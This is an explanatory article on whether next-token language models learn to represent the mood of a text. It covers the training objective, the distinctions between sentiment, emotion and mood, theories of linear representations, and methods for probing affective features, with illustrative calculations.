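# Do language models trained to predict the next token learn the mood of a text?

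## What it would mean for a language model to learn mood

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Developers train these models to predict enormous amounts of writing, for the most part without labels marking passages as sad, cheerful or tense. Even so, researchers since 2017 have found that the numbers such models compute internally often track the sentiment or emotion of the text. It is harder to establish whether they also track mood, the tone a passage can have even when nobody in it is upset.

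For concreteness, take a made-up passage that breaks off in mid-sentence:

> The kitchen clock had stopped at ten past four, some time in March. She set out two cups, looked at them, and put one back on the shelf. Next door a boy was kicking a ball against the wall. She ran the tap until the water came warm and then let it run. Through the window, the light was

No word in this passage names a feeling, yet "going" or "failing" would continue it well and "glorious" would jar, even though "glorious" is grammatical and fits the weather. To rank those words correctly, a model needs English grammar, some facts about evenings, and a way to combine the stopped clock, the second cup and the running tap, since no single detail is enough. It could combine them into a general estimate of how gloomy the passage is. It could also use much narrower associations, such as one between the unused cup and bereavement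 and another between bereavement and dusk. Both methods produce the same word, so a good continuation can't by itself show which one the model used.

### The next-token objective

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". An imaginary model with a vocabulary of four words gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of being the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The network computes a score for each word, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

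Training compares those probabilities with the word that really comes next. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the measure of error, the cross-entropy loss. At position $t$ the model has the text up to $w_t$ and outputs a distribution $\hat y_t$ over the vocabulary $V$. The loss is

$$L_{CE}(\hat y_t, y_t) = -\sum_{w \in V} y_t[w]\,\log \hat y_t[w]$$

where $y_t$ is 1 for the true next word and 0 for every other. All the terms but one therefore vanish, and the average over a text of length $T$ comes to

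$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \hat y_t[w_{t+1}]$$

If the next word is "all", the loss at that point is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights (its trainable numbers) to lower the average loss. Whatever the model guessed, the true word is added to the context for the next prediction. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the word that comes next.

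The formula doesn't refer to mood or meaning. A representation of mood can lower the loss only by improving the probability of some later word, and many words are easy to predict without it. Jurafsky and Martin describe a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used around 1950, in which people guessed a text letter by letter and were corrected when they were wrong. They needed the most correction at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations were possible. Mood could help a model predict what follows "Through the window, the light was" because many continuations are possible there, but it would be little help in predicting the "the" before "window".

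Shannon's players guessed characters. Most current models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. English tokens are mostly whole words, but one twelve-word German title in the textbook breaks into 27 tokens. A model can also predict bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain English letter takes one byte. The formula is the same in each case, but the amount of text each prediction covers changes. A byte-level model needs seven predictions to produce "failing", and after "fai" the rest is mostly spelling, so any effect of tone falls on the first letter or two.

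To get from the text to the probabilities, the model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers, each of which computes new vectors. The numbers in these intermediate vectors are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations differ for every text, and the pattern they form for a given text is the model's representation of it. A feature is a property of the text that an observer can read from that pattern, often along one direction or in one unit (a single number in the vector).

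All of this happens in pretraining, and the result is a base model. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages, which together make up post-training: the developers train the model on instructions with suitable responses, then on people's preferences between responses, then on reasoning problems with checkable answers. The difference matters here more than it might seem to. Among the textbook's examples of instruction data is a request to label the sentiment of "The movie wasn't that great". A model that has trained on many such items has had explicit lessons in sentiment, so a base model gives cleaner evidence about what prediction alone can teach. (Even that evidence isn't perfectly clean, since the web contains plenty of reviews with a star rating printed next to them.)

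### Sentiment, emotion and mood

People who study feeling in text haven't always kept their terms apart. Généreux and Evans, whose 2012 work *Pattern Recognition in Narrative* (2014) reviews, treated "mood", "affective state" and "emotion" as identical. For the question of what a language model learns, that won't do, because the properties behind these words come apart easily:

- Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is about its subject. *This kettle is the best thing I've bought all year.*
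- Valence and arousal are two scales, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to excited. *The whole stand leapt up when the ball went in* scores high on both.
- A named emotion, such as anger or fear, belongs to a moment, a person or an event. *Marta was furious that the train had left without her.*
- Mood is an affective tone that lasts across a passage and need not be about any one thing. *It was the third Sunday of rain, and the bunting still hung across the street.* One sentence can only hint at it.

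The distinction between emotion and mood comes from psychology. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, take it from Klaus Scherer, who defines an emotion as a fairly brief response to an event of major significance and a mood as a diffuse feeling that is weaker, lasts longer, and often has no apparent cause. "Angry" and "proud" describe emotions in his scheme, while "gloomy" and "listless" describe moods. Sentiment would fall under what he calls attitudes, which are a person's lasting likes and dislikes.

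Jurafsky and Martin also note that researchers often use valence directly as a measure of sentiment. This is convenient and works for kettle reviews, but "a superb novel about a family starving through a siege" expresses a favourable attitude towards a book with dreadful content. A sentiment classifier should label the phrase "positive" and a detector of gloom should not, so a model that classifies sentiment well doesn't necessarily detect mood well.

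*Focus on Change* (2023), a paper on predicting people's moods, summarises psychological research that describes moods as lasting from minutes to days, strengthening similar emotions and weakening others. Something inside a language model would presumably have to behave similarly to count as a mood, whether or not the model feels anything. It should stay fairly steady from sentence to sentence and affect which emotions the people in the text are likely to feel next. Activity that rises at "furious" and disappears two words later represents an emotion at most.

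### Whose feelings

In the kitchen passage, the woman's feelings more or less match the mood of the text. If the same minute were told from the point of view of the boy on the other side of the wall, the character's feelings would be cheerful, but an attentive reader might still find the scene bleak.

*Affect as a proxy for literary mood* (Öhman and Rossi, 2023) defines mood as how the reader feels about a text and tone as how the implied author, the version of the author that the text projects, feels about it. It distinguishes both from the emotions of characters and narrators and from the reactions of the book's first readers. One of its examples is Frans Emil Sillanpää's 1919 novel *Hurskas kurjuus*, which opens with the execution of a poor tenant farmer. The narrator expresses trust in the future of the Finnish nation, and the first readers were confused by the book. Annotators asked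 for the emotion of that text could reasonably give different answers, depending on whether they considered the execution, the narrator's trust or the first readers' confusion.

The data that researchers use to study language models has the same ambiguity. A star rating records the writer's attitude, while a label on a Reddit comment usually records what a paid reader thought the writer was feeling. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant model from the AI company Anthropic, starting with short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. A model could track characters' emotions very well and still have no representation of the reader's mood.

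### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose a researcher has settled on a property and on whose it is. "The model has learned it" can still mean several things, and each claim below is stronger than the one above it:

1. An observer can decode the property from the model's activations.
2. The activations hold the property in a simple form, such as one direction or one unit, that stays the same across topics and kinds of text.
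3. The model uses the property when it predicts the next token.

Decoding is comparatively easy to show. Gagne and Dayan (2023), in *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, ran GPT-2, an early next-token model, on two million sentences from Reddit and trained small predictors on its activations at each token. The predictors used an unfinished sentence to forecast the range of scores the finished sentence might get for valence, determination, admiration, annoyance or anxiety. On a million new sentences, the share of valence scores that fell below each predicted level differed from the forecast share by less than one percentage point. For the four emotions, the largest errors were between 2 and 7 points. One weakness is that the scores came from other language models, trained on human judgements. Still, GPT-2's activations evidently contain information about a sentence's mood.

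It doesn't follow that GPT-2 uses it. Gagne and Dayan also generated more negative text by raising the probability of tokens for which their predictors forecast a negative ending. But they did this reweighting outside GPT-2, so the result doesn't show how GPT-2 makes its own predictions.

A decoder can also do well on test dialogues and then fail on ordinary documents. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to detect a speaker's emotional state at every token, even when the speaker is talking about something else, which is about as close as their study gets to a lasting mood. It chose the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content, and they suspected that it had learned quirks of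 its training data.

A model can represent mood in a simple form that doesn't stand out in its activations. In *Representing affect information in word embeddings*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides of them. They fed it single words and compared its activations with human ratings. The two main axes along which the activations varied were almost unrelated to affect, with no correlation above 0.14 with rated valence, arousal or dominance (how much control a word suggests). Yet a simple linear classifier trained on the same activations sorted strongly emotional words into high and low valence with 93% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT does not "saliently" encode affect, and the qualifier matters because the classifier could still recover valence from the activations.

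To show that a model uses a property such as mood, researchers have to intervene on the model. For instance, they can remove the property from the activations and see whether the predictions get worse, or add more of it and see how the output changes. These results need careful interpretation, because a large enough change along some direction may alter what a model writes even if the model hardly relies on that direction in normal operation.

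### What the answer may depend on

The answer may depend on the training objective, the affective property in question, and the amount and kind of text. BERT, for example, is trained to predict missing words from the words both before and after them, so results for BERT don't establish what next-token training does.

The property clearly matters in the results of Zhang and colleagues: the classifier that reached 93% for valence managed 85% for arousal and 82% for dominance. So does the text. When they took each word's activations from its appearances in film reviews, instead of feeding BERT the bare word, accuracy for valence on a broader set of words went from 76% to 85%. (The reviews were only input at that stage, and BERT did no further training on them. What a model trains on is a further variable.)

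Hardly anyone has labelled texts for mood itself. The survey *Computational Storytelling and Emotions* (2022) lists the main collections of text with emotion labels, including GoEmotions, which has 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotion categories plus neutral. The labels in these collections are either categories of emotion or positions on scales like valence, and none are for mood. Most of the evidence about language models therefore concerns sentiment and named emotions, so any conclusion about mood must be partly extrapolation.

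Öhman and Rossi knew of no study before their own pilot that combined emotion detection with the study of mood in texts. They gathered 975 Finnish books, counted the emotion words in the opening paragraphs, weighted by intensity, and compared the totals for four works with expert readings. They judged the match good, but it looks weaker for one of the four, Juhani Aho's *Rautatie* (1884). Critics read the novel as melancholy, but its opening scores 21.2 for anticipation, 16.7 for trust and only 5.5 for sadness. One reason is that the word list contains few sad words. Another, which Öhman and Rossi point out, is that Aho's melancholy also comes from loosened syntax and sentences that trail off in ellipses. A count of emotion words leaves out the ellipses. A next-token model receives them as input, but without mood labels it is hard to check whether its activations represent them as melancholy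 or just as punctuation.

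## Why predicting the next token could reward a representation of mood

In a hypothetical collection of stories, half gloomy and half cheerful, the words "The morning was" appear often. The next word is "grey" with probability 0.30 in the gloomy stories and 0.10 in the cheerful ones. A model that ignores mood can do no better than give "grey" the average probability, 0.20, every time. These figures are invented, but they are enough to calculate how much worse a model's predictions would be if it ignored mood.

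### What knowing the mood is worth

To keep the sums short, lump every word other than "grey" into a single alternative. The uncertainty about an event of probability $p$ is its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is also the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any predictor can reach at that point. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural, as in the loss formula of the previous section. One bit is 0.693 nats.

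Without the mood, the uncertainty is $H(0.20)$, or 0.722 bits. With it, the uncertainty is 0.881 bits in gloomy passages and 0.469 in cheerful ones, which averages 0.675. Knowing the mood therefore saves 0.047 bits. (It may look odd that the uncertainty goes up in gloomy passages. Knowing the mood still helps there, because a model that sticks to 0.20 has an average loss of 0.922.)

That is a very small reduction in loss, and many words offer no such reduction. If knowing the mood helped at only one point in fifty, the average loss would fall by less than 0.001 bits per word. Learning spelling, grammar and topic reduces the loss far more, so a network in training has much else to improve first.

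On the other side of the ledger, mood lasts. Suppose that a passage has already contained five such points, with "grey" at two of them and some other word at three. The odds of gloom start at 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule each "grey" multiplies them by 0.30/0.10, or 3, and each other word multiplies them by 0.70/0.90, or 7/9:

$$3^2 \times \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^3 \approx 4.23$$

Odds of 4.23 to 1 correspond to a 0.81 probability that the passage is gloomy, so at the next such point the model should give "grey" a probability of about 0.26 instead of 0.20. More text provides stronger evidence. If "grey" appears at six of twenty such points, the rate expected in a gloomy passage, the probability of gloom is 0.96.

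The model has to infer the mood from the text, and it will make some poor predictions while doing so. But a model that starts at even odds and updates by Bayes' rule gives every passage at least half the probability that a model given the mood in advance would give it. Halving a probability adds one bit of loss, so inferring the mood adds at most one bit in total, however long the passage. A model that ignores mood loses 0.047 bits at every such point, which comes to 4.7 bits after a hundred of them.

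Tracking mood helps prediction only if the mood persists. If the passage drew a new mood at random before each "The morning was", the earlier words would not help predict the next one. A property that lasts for pages can therefore be worth tracking even if it affects each word only slightly, but a flash of anger is worth tracking only if it strongly affects the next few words.

### Sentiment as sentence completion

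The arithmetic gives a reason to use mood, but it doesn't show that an observer could read the mood from a network trained on prediction. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, prove a result that addresses this gap for text classification, with sentiment as their main example.

A perfect next-word model could be used to tell whether a film review is positive by comparing the probability that ":)" comes next with the probability of ":(". But most of the probability will go to words like "The" that begin another sentence, so Saunshi and colleagues suggest adding a prompt such as "This movie is" and comparing adjectives like "good" and "boring". Both methods classify the review using a weighted sum of next-word probabilities, with positive weights on some words, negative weights on others and zero on the rest.

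They call a classification task natural if a weighted sum of this kind solves it. More exactly, a task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if some set of weights, none larger than $B$ in size, achieves an average classification loss of at most $\tau$ when applied to the true next-word probabilities. Their theorem then covers any model whose average cross-entropy is within $\epsilon$ nats of the minimum. Using the model's own probabilities in place of the true ones, a linear classifier can reach

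$$\text{classification loss} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how well the training text covers the texts to be classified. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the training text, $\gamma$ is about 0.001.

The proof has three steps. First, replacing the true probabilities with the model's changes the weighted sum, and the classification loss can rise by no more than the typical size of that change. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the square of the change is at most $2B^2$ times the model's excess cross-entropy on the same text. Third, the average error on reviews is at most $1/\gamma$ times the average error on the training text, since at worst every error falls on a review.

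To apply this bound to the morning example, assume that the earlier text always makes the mood plain. A weight of 8 on "grey" and −2 on everything else then gives exactly +1 in gloomy passages and −1 in cheerful ones, and no set of smaller weights separates the two moods by as much. So $B$ is 8 and $\tau$ is 0. On the hinge loss, one of the measures the theorem allows, a classifier that always outputs zero scores 1, so the bound is informative only when $128\epsilon/\gamma$ is below 1.

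Even if the training text consisted only of such points, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.0078 nats. The full saving from knowing the mood is 0.032 nats, so the model must already have captured about three quarters of it before the theorem guarantees that anyone can classify mood from its predictions. If only one point in a thousand is of this kind, the average excess loss must be below 0.0000078 nats per word. Nobody can check whether a real model meets that standard, because nobody has the true distribution of English text.

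This is the worst case, though. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a sharper version, in which the coefficient that replaces $\gamma$ is close to 1 if the model's errors look random and aren't concentrated in the texts in question. The theorem is best read as an account of what helps: better prediction, a task whose answer shows in the next word, and training text that resembles the task.

They also tested the idea on a small version of GPT-2, using sentences from film reviews with sentiment labels (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank). A linear classifier that used only GPT-2's probabilities for about 30 relevant tokens was right on 82.6% of the sentences, or 85.4% with a prompt added. With only one or two tokens for each class, it was right on 78.7%. Using a random mixture of all the next-word probabilities gave 67.5%, so the choice of words matters. These results are direct evidence that next-word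 predictions contain information about sentiment, as the argument requires.

A linear classifier on GPT-2's 768 output activations did better still, reaching 87.5%, and the theory only partly explains why. To get from probabilities to activations, Saunshi and colleagues must also assume, roughly, that the vectors a network uses for the words in its vocabulary are spread out like draws from a bell curve. If so, the activations would be linearly related to an average of those word vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The relation was loose in GPT-2, where the best linear fit left a residual of 28% on the film-review sentences and 18% on longer reviews from IMDb.

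The argument is harder to apply to mood than to sentiment. Reviewers write sentences like "this movie is boring", but novelists rarely follow a bleak paragraph with "this passage is gloomy". Mood instead slightly changes the probabilities of many words, such as "grey", "failing" and "empty". Detecting such small effects requires large weights, which increase $B$, and the bound gets worse in proportion to $B$. Adding a prompt such as "The mood of this passage is" would concentrate the probability on useful words, but hardly any training text contains a story followed by those words, so $\gamma$ would shrink, which also worsens the bound.

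### Why a concept might become a direction

A separate line of theory starts from the text instead of the task. Researchers treat each text as the product of latent concepts (hidden properties such as topic, tense or sentiment) and ask what a network trained to predict the text must compute about these concepts.

Part of the reason is the softmax function. A network turns the text so far, $x$, into a vector $f(x)$, and has a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token $y$. The score of a token is the inner product of $f(x)$ and $g(y)$, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds of one token against the other. In the example, the log-odds of "grey" against the alternative are −2.20 in cheerful passages and −0.85 in gloomy ones, so the network has to raise them by 1.35 when the passage is gloomy. If "failing" and "empty" are also more likely in gloomy passages, the network can raise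 all three scores by moving $f(x)$ in a single direction, provided that the vectors of all three words point partly along it.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) turns this into theorems. In its model of language, every concept is a yes-or-no variable. The context fixes some of these variables and leaves the others to chance, and all the values together determine the next token. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token is "king" or "queen" depending on gender. The paper proves that if a network learns log-odds for a concept that don't depend on the other concepts, then the vector differences for that concept ("king" minus "queen", "man" minus "woman") are parallel, except in a part of the space that the theorem doesn't constrain. Independent concepts meet this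 condition on the log-odds.

A second argument, based on training, applies to cases where the condition fails. Learning that a token is almost impossible in some context means pushing its score down without limit. Gradient descent on that problem settles on the direction that separates the two cases by the widest margin. Token pairs that differ in the same concept all end up with that direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences between token vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means perfectly parallel.

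Jiang and colleagues' assumptions fit gender, as in "king" and "queen", much better than they fit mood. They assume that the next token reveals the value of every concept, but "grey" doesn't reveal gloom. A reader who sees only one "grey" should put the probability of a gloomy passage at 0.75. Their argument from training concerns probabilities close to zero, which 0.30 and 0.10 are not. They mention positive against negative sentiment as an example of a concept, but their tests on LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, used translations and pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, along with 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepted" for tense or "Austria" and "Vienna" for capitals. None of the 27 is about mood or emotion.

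A result that fits the gloomy morning more closely comes from Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They drop the requirement that text reveal its concepts exactly, and allow the concepts to depend on one another in any way. They conclude that a network's activations are approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

where each $c_i$ is one possible combination of concept values, $p(c_i \mid x)$ is its probability given the text so far (its posterior probability), and $A$ and $b$ are a fixed matrix and vector. For two texts that differ in a single yes-or-no concept, the difference in activations lies along one direction.

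If that is right, the activation for gloom should behave like a running total. Each "grey" would raise it by the logarithm of 3, about 1.10 nats, and any other word at such a point would lower it by 0.25. After two "greys" and three other words, the total is 1.44, the logarithm of odds of 4.23 to 1. The formula describes a graded quantity that grows as evidence comes in, which is roughly what we would hope to find for mood.

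This result requires that the model has learned the true next-token probabilities and that the tokens are varied enough for their vectors to span the space. Most importantly, the approximation becomes good only as the text, including the next token, comes close to determining which concepts produced it. A probability of 0.81 is some way short of that. Liu and colleagues note that a speaker's tone may influence a sentence yet be unobservable in its surface text, which is the difficult case for mood. In their simulations, linear classifiers recovered the concepts better when the observed data had more variables and so revealed more about the concepts, which agrees with the theory. They tested real models, including LLaMA-2 and the open Pythia family, on the same 27 word-pair concepts, so this account has not been tested on affect either.

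A follow-up, *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), moves from combinations of concepts to single concepts. It describes the activations as a mixture of log-probabilities, with a separate set for each concept, so mood would have its own component. This assumes that the context alone leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. In the example, the five earlier words leave 0.70 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the mood, and twenty words with six "greys" still leave 0.26 bits. A long and consistently gloomy chapter might come close to meeting the assumption, but a paragraph usually wouldn't. The paper's comparison of extracted features with known concepts again relies on the 27 word pairs.

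### Mood as a summary

One objection to the worked example above is that it compares a model that knows the mood with one that doesn't, as though the mood came from outside the text. In practice, a model has to estimate the mood from the earlier words, so the estimate can't add any information to what it already has. A table that listed the right next-token probabilities for every possible context wouldn't need an entry for mood.

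Almost every long context is new, so no table could list the right prediction for each one. An estimate of mood compresses the context. Twenty points at which "grey" either did or didn't appear can produce 1,048,576 different sequences, but the odds that the text is gloomy depend only on the number of "greys", which has 21 possible values. A model that uses these odds can treat a new sequence like every other sequence with the same count.

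A summary also reduces the number of associations a model has to learn. Suppose that 200 details suggest gloom (a stopped clock, an unused cup) and that gloom makes 200 later words more likely. Linking every detail directly to every word takes 40,000 associations. Linking the details to one shared quantity, and that quantity to the words, takes 400, and it also connects details to words they never appeared with in training. This seems to be the strongest reason to expect something like mood to emerge, but it holds only to the extent that the details predict the same words. If stopped clocks mostly lead to words about death and unused cups to words about absence, the direct links predict better.

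The summary could represent something narrower than mood. In the example, a count of "greys" works as well as an estimate of gloom, and an observer who found the quantity in the activations could call it either. "Mood" is the better description only if very different details contribute to the same quantity and that quantity affects predictions of very different words.

How much a network needs a summary depends on its design. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a vector of fixed size, called its state. It can't look back at earlier words, so the state has to hold whatever the network will need from them. If "The morning was" appears again 300 words later, the state must still hold the odds of gloom after 300 updates. Its limited size favours a running total over a list of the details behind it.

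A transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most of its successors, keeps vectors for all the tokens in its context, and a mechanism called attention lets each new position combine them. It can therefore add up the contributions of the five earlier points only when it reaches "The morning was". The total would then appear in the activations at that position and perhaps nowhere else. This weakens the pressure to keep a running total, though a transformer may still do better to summarise early, because it has only a fixed number of layers in which to turn earlier words into a prediction, and many later positions can reuse a total computed at an earlier one.

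This contrast comes from reasoning about the two designs, and the theories above can't settle it. Jiang and colleagues argue that linear structure doesn't depend on the architecture, but their argument, like those of Liu and of Saunshi, concerns the final vector from which a network predicts the next token. It doesn't establish whether the network carried an estimate of mood through the preceding 300 words or computed one only at the end. Researchers first found a sentiment unit in a recurrent network, so that finding is only a weak reason to expect one in a transformer.

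### Which concepts get left out

These theories describe idealised models with all the capacity and data they need, but a real network has limited amounts of both and may never learn a concept that would lower its loss only slightly.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, study the order in which concepts emerge. Their analysis uses no hidden variables and starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise. After centring the table, they use singular value decomposition to break it into independent patterns, each with a strength, and they call each pattern a concept. In a simplified version of training that uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, a pattern of strength $\sigma$ emerges at a time proportional to $1/\sigma$, so stronger patterns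 emerge first.

A pattern's strength depends partly on how common it is. In one of their constructed cases, each common category occurs in $R$ times as many contexts as each rare one, and its patterns are $\sqrt{R}$ times as strong. With $R$ at 100, the network learns the distinctions among common categories ten times sooner. They saw a similar order in a small transformer trained on sentences of the form "The organism that lives in water is", which distinguished animals from plants after 20 passes through the data but needed between 40 and 200 for finer categories. When they limited the simplified model to three dimensions, it kept only the three strongest patterns. A mood that affects few contexts could therefore be learned late in training or not at all.

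This theory is hard to apply to "grey" because the table records whether a word ever follows a context, not how often. Given enough text, "grey" follows "The morning was" in both moods, so both columns hold a 1 and the difference between 0.30 and 0.10 disappears. With limited text, some of the difference can remain by chance. If a context occurs only five times, "grey" will be missing from it with probability 0.17 in a gloomy passage and 0.59 in a cheerful one. The table matters most in the limit of very long training, where the scores that depend on it grow without bound and dominate the rest. Real training stops well short of that limit, so the theory may not describe how a network handles graded preferences like those that mood produces.

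Zhao and Thrampoulidis include sentiment in what they call semantics, but the categories they highlight in two simplified text collections are ones such as verb tenses, proper names, months and numbers. They attribute the emphasis on grammar to small samples and simple contexts. The contexts were two to six tokens long, which is probably too short to convey a mood.

A concept can also have too little effect on the next token to be worth learning. The saving is roughly proportional to the square of the effect. If "grey" had a probability of 0.21 in gloomy passages and 0.19 in cheerful ones, a tenth of the original difference, knowing the mood would save about 0.0005 bits at each such point, or a hundredth of the original saving. Many of mood's effects on prose may be this small.

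Finally, a model may gain little from learning mood if it has already learned a concept that correlates with mood. Suppose that every story is about either a funeral or a wedding, that funerals are gloomy and weddings cheerful nine times out of ten, and that the choice of "grey" depends only on the mood. A model that can tell the two topics apart, which it has many other reasons to learn, already saves 0.030 of the available 0.047 bits. Learning the mood as well would save only another 0.017. A network with little spare capacity might therefore learn only the topic. Someone looking for gloom in its activations would still find a fairly good signal, but it would be wrong for cheerful funerals and gloomy weddings.

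## How affective features are probed and tested

To test whether a model has learned mood and not just topic, researchers need texts that pair the same topic with different moods. They should include enough cheerful funerals and gloomy weddings that a classifier that detects only the topic would be right half the time. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote 96 short scenes with this problem in mind, covering eight emotions in three topics each. Grief, for example, follows a bereavement in some scenes and a ruined career or the end of a relationship in others.

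A poor choice of texts can also hide a feature. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), arousal was hard to find in the activations of open models, but easier when the researchers used stories written by Gemma, a Google model. The improvement appeared in both models they compared, perhaps because Gemma's stories varied more in intensity. Anyone who had used only the other stories might have concluded that the models barely represent arousal.

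### Where to look

A 200-token passage produces 5,600 activation vectors in a model with 28 layers, and the researcher has to decide which to use. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, average the vectors over all tokens within each layer. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) uses the last token, the only one whose activations can reflect the whole text in a next-token model.

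Averaging can mislead researchers studying mood. If an activation for sadness is 10 at four of the 200 tokens and 0 at the rest, its average is 0.2. The average is the same if the activation stays at 0.2 throughout, but only the steady activation could represent a lasting tone. Researchers therefore also have to look at the values token by token.

To choose a layer, researchers usually try all of them and keep the best. The highest of 29 noisy scores is partly luck, so researchers shouldn't report a score on the texts they used to choose the layer. Bollepally and colleagues chose by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the training texts and testing on the remaining fifth. Layer 11 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, scored highest, at 65.6%. It then scored 63.6% on texts they had set aside at the start.

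In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They scored each layer on Reddit comments and on dialogues and used the worse result, which favours layers where emotion features work on both kinds of text.

### Finding the feature

Write $h_i$ for the activation vector of text $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the text is gloomy and 0 if it is cheerful. A logistic-regression probe estimates the probability of gloom as

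$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}}$$

The language model's weights stay fixed. Only the vector $w$ and the number $b$ change in training, which lowers

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, explain that penalising the squared weights encourages the probe to use groups of related units, whereas penalising their absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero. The absolute-value penalty is useful for testing whether a few units are enough. When Bollepally and colleagues tried it, 63.4% of the weights became zero and accuracy fell only from 63.6% to 60.9%, but the probe still needed more than 850 of the 3,072 units for each emotion. For graded properties such as valence, researchers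 can predict a number instead of a class, as *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) does with ridge regression.

A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of the cheerful texts from that of the gloomy ones:

$$v=\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}h_i-\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}h_i$$

If every gloomy text has a cheerful twin that differs in only a few words, the researcher can instead take the difference $d_i$ within each pair, which cancels much of what the twins share, such as topic and length. The first principal component of these differences is the direction along which they are largest overall:

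$$u_1=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\sum_i (u\cdot d_i)^2$$

Standard software subtracts the average difference before it computes the principal component, which removes what all the pairs have in common. The researcher has to switch that step off, or reverse the sign of a random half of the differences so that their average is close to zero and subtracting it changes little.

These methods can agree closely. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the logistic-regression and difference-of-means directions for sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2. But the methods can also differ. Suppose that unit A averages 2 in gloomy passages and 0 in cheerful ones, while unit B averages 0 in both. Both units also vary for reasons unrelated to mood. This variation follows a bell curve with a standard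 deviation of 1 in each unit, and its correlation between the two units is 0.8.

The difference of means is then (2, 0), which ignores unit B and classifies 84% of passages correctly. A logistic probe reaches 95% by giving unit B −0.8 times the weight of unit A, which cancels much of the irrelevant variation in A. The probe is therefore better for measuring how much an observer can read from the activations. But unit B has the same average in both moods, so the probe's direction is a poor guide to what changes inside the model when a passage becomes gloomier.

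A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions $d_k$ out of a large dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_k f_k d_k$$

For any one text, nearly all the strengths $f_k$ are zero. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 directions for a Gemma model whose activation vectors have 3,584 numbers. The vectors rebuilt from these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, so some information was lost.

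Researchers also have to work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it or the words it makes more likely, and they can easily get this wrong. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the top-ranked features for boredom, excitement and confusion in a Llama model made words such as "waiting", "festival" and "street" more likely. These features seem to represent the scenes in which people have these emotions rather than the emotions themselves.

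### What else could produce the score

Suppose that a probe on some layer of a language model is right about 88% of 1,000 new passages, half of them gloomy and half cheerful. A classifier that receives only the number of times each word occurs is right about 85%. A probe on an untrained network of the same shape, whose weights still have their random starting values, is right about 70%. (These figures are invented.)

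The probe's accuracy is 38 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so the activations contain information about the labels. But a probe on an untrained network with random weights also scores 20 points above guessing. Random weights transform the words but preserve information about them, and the probe can learn from its labelled examples which of the resulting patterns go with "grave". The other 18 points come from the language model's training, which may only have given similar vectors to words with similar meanings.

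The three-point lead over word counts is harder to interpret. It depends on which passages each classifier gets wrong, and two very different patterns fit the same scores:

| | Both right | Only the probe right | Only word counts right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated | 748 | 132 | 102 | 18 |
| Errors mostly shared | 820 | 60 | 30 | 90 |

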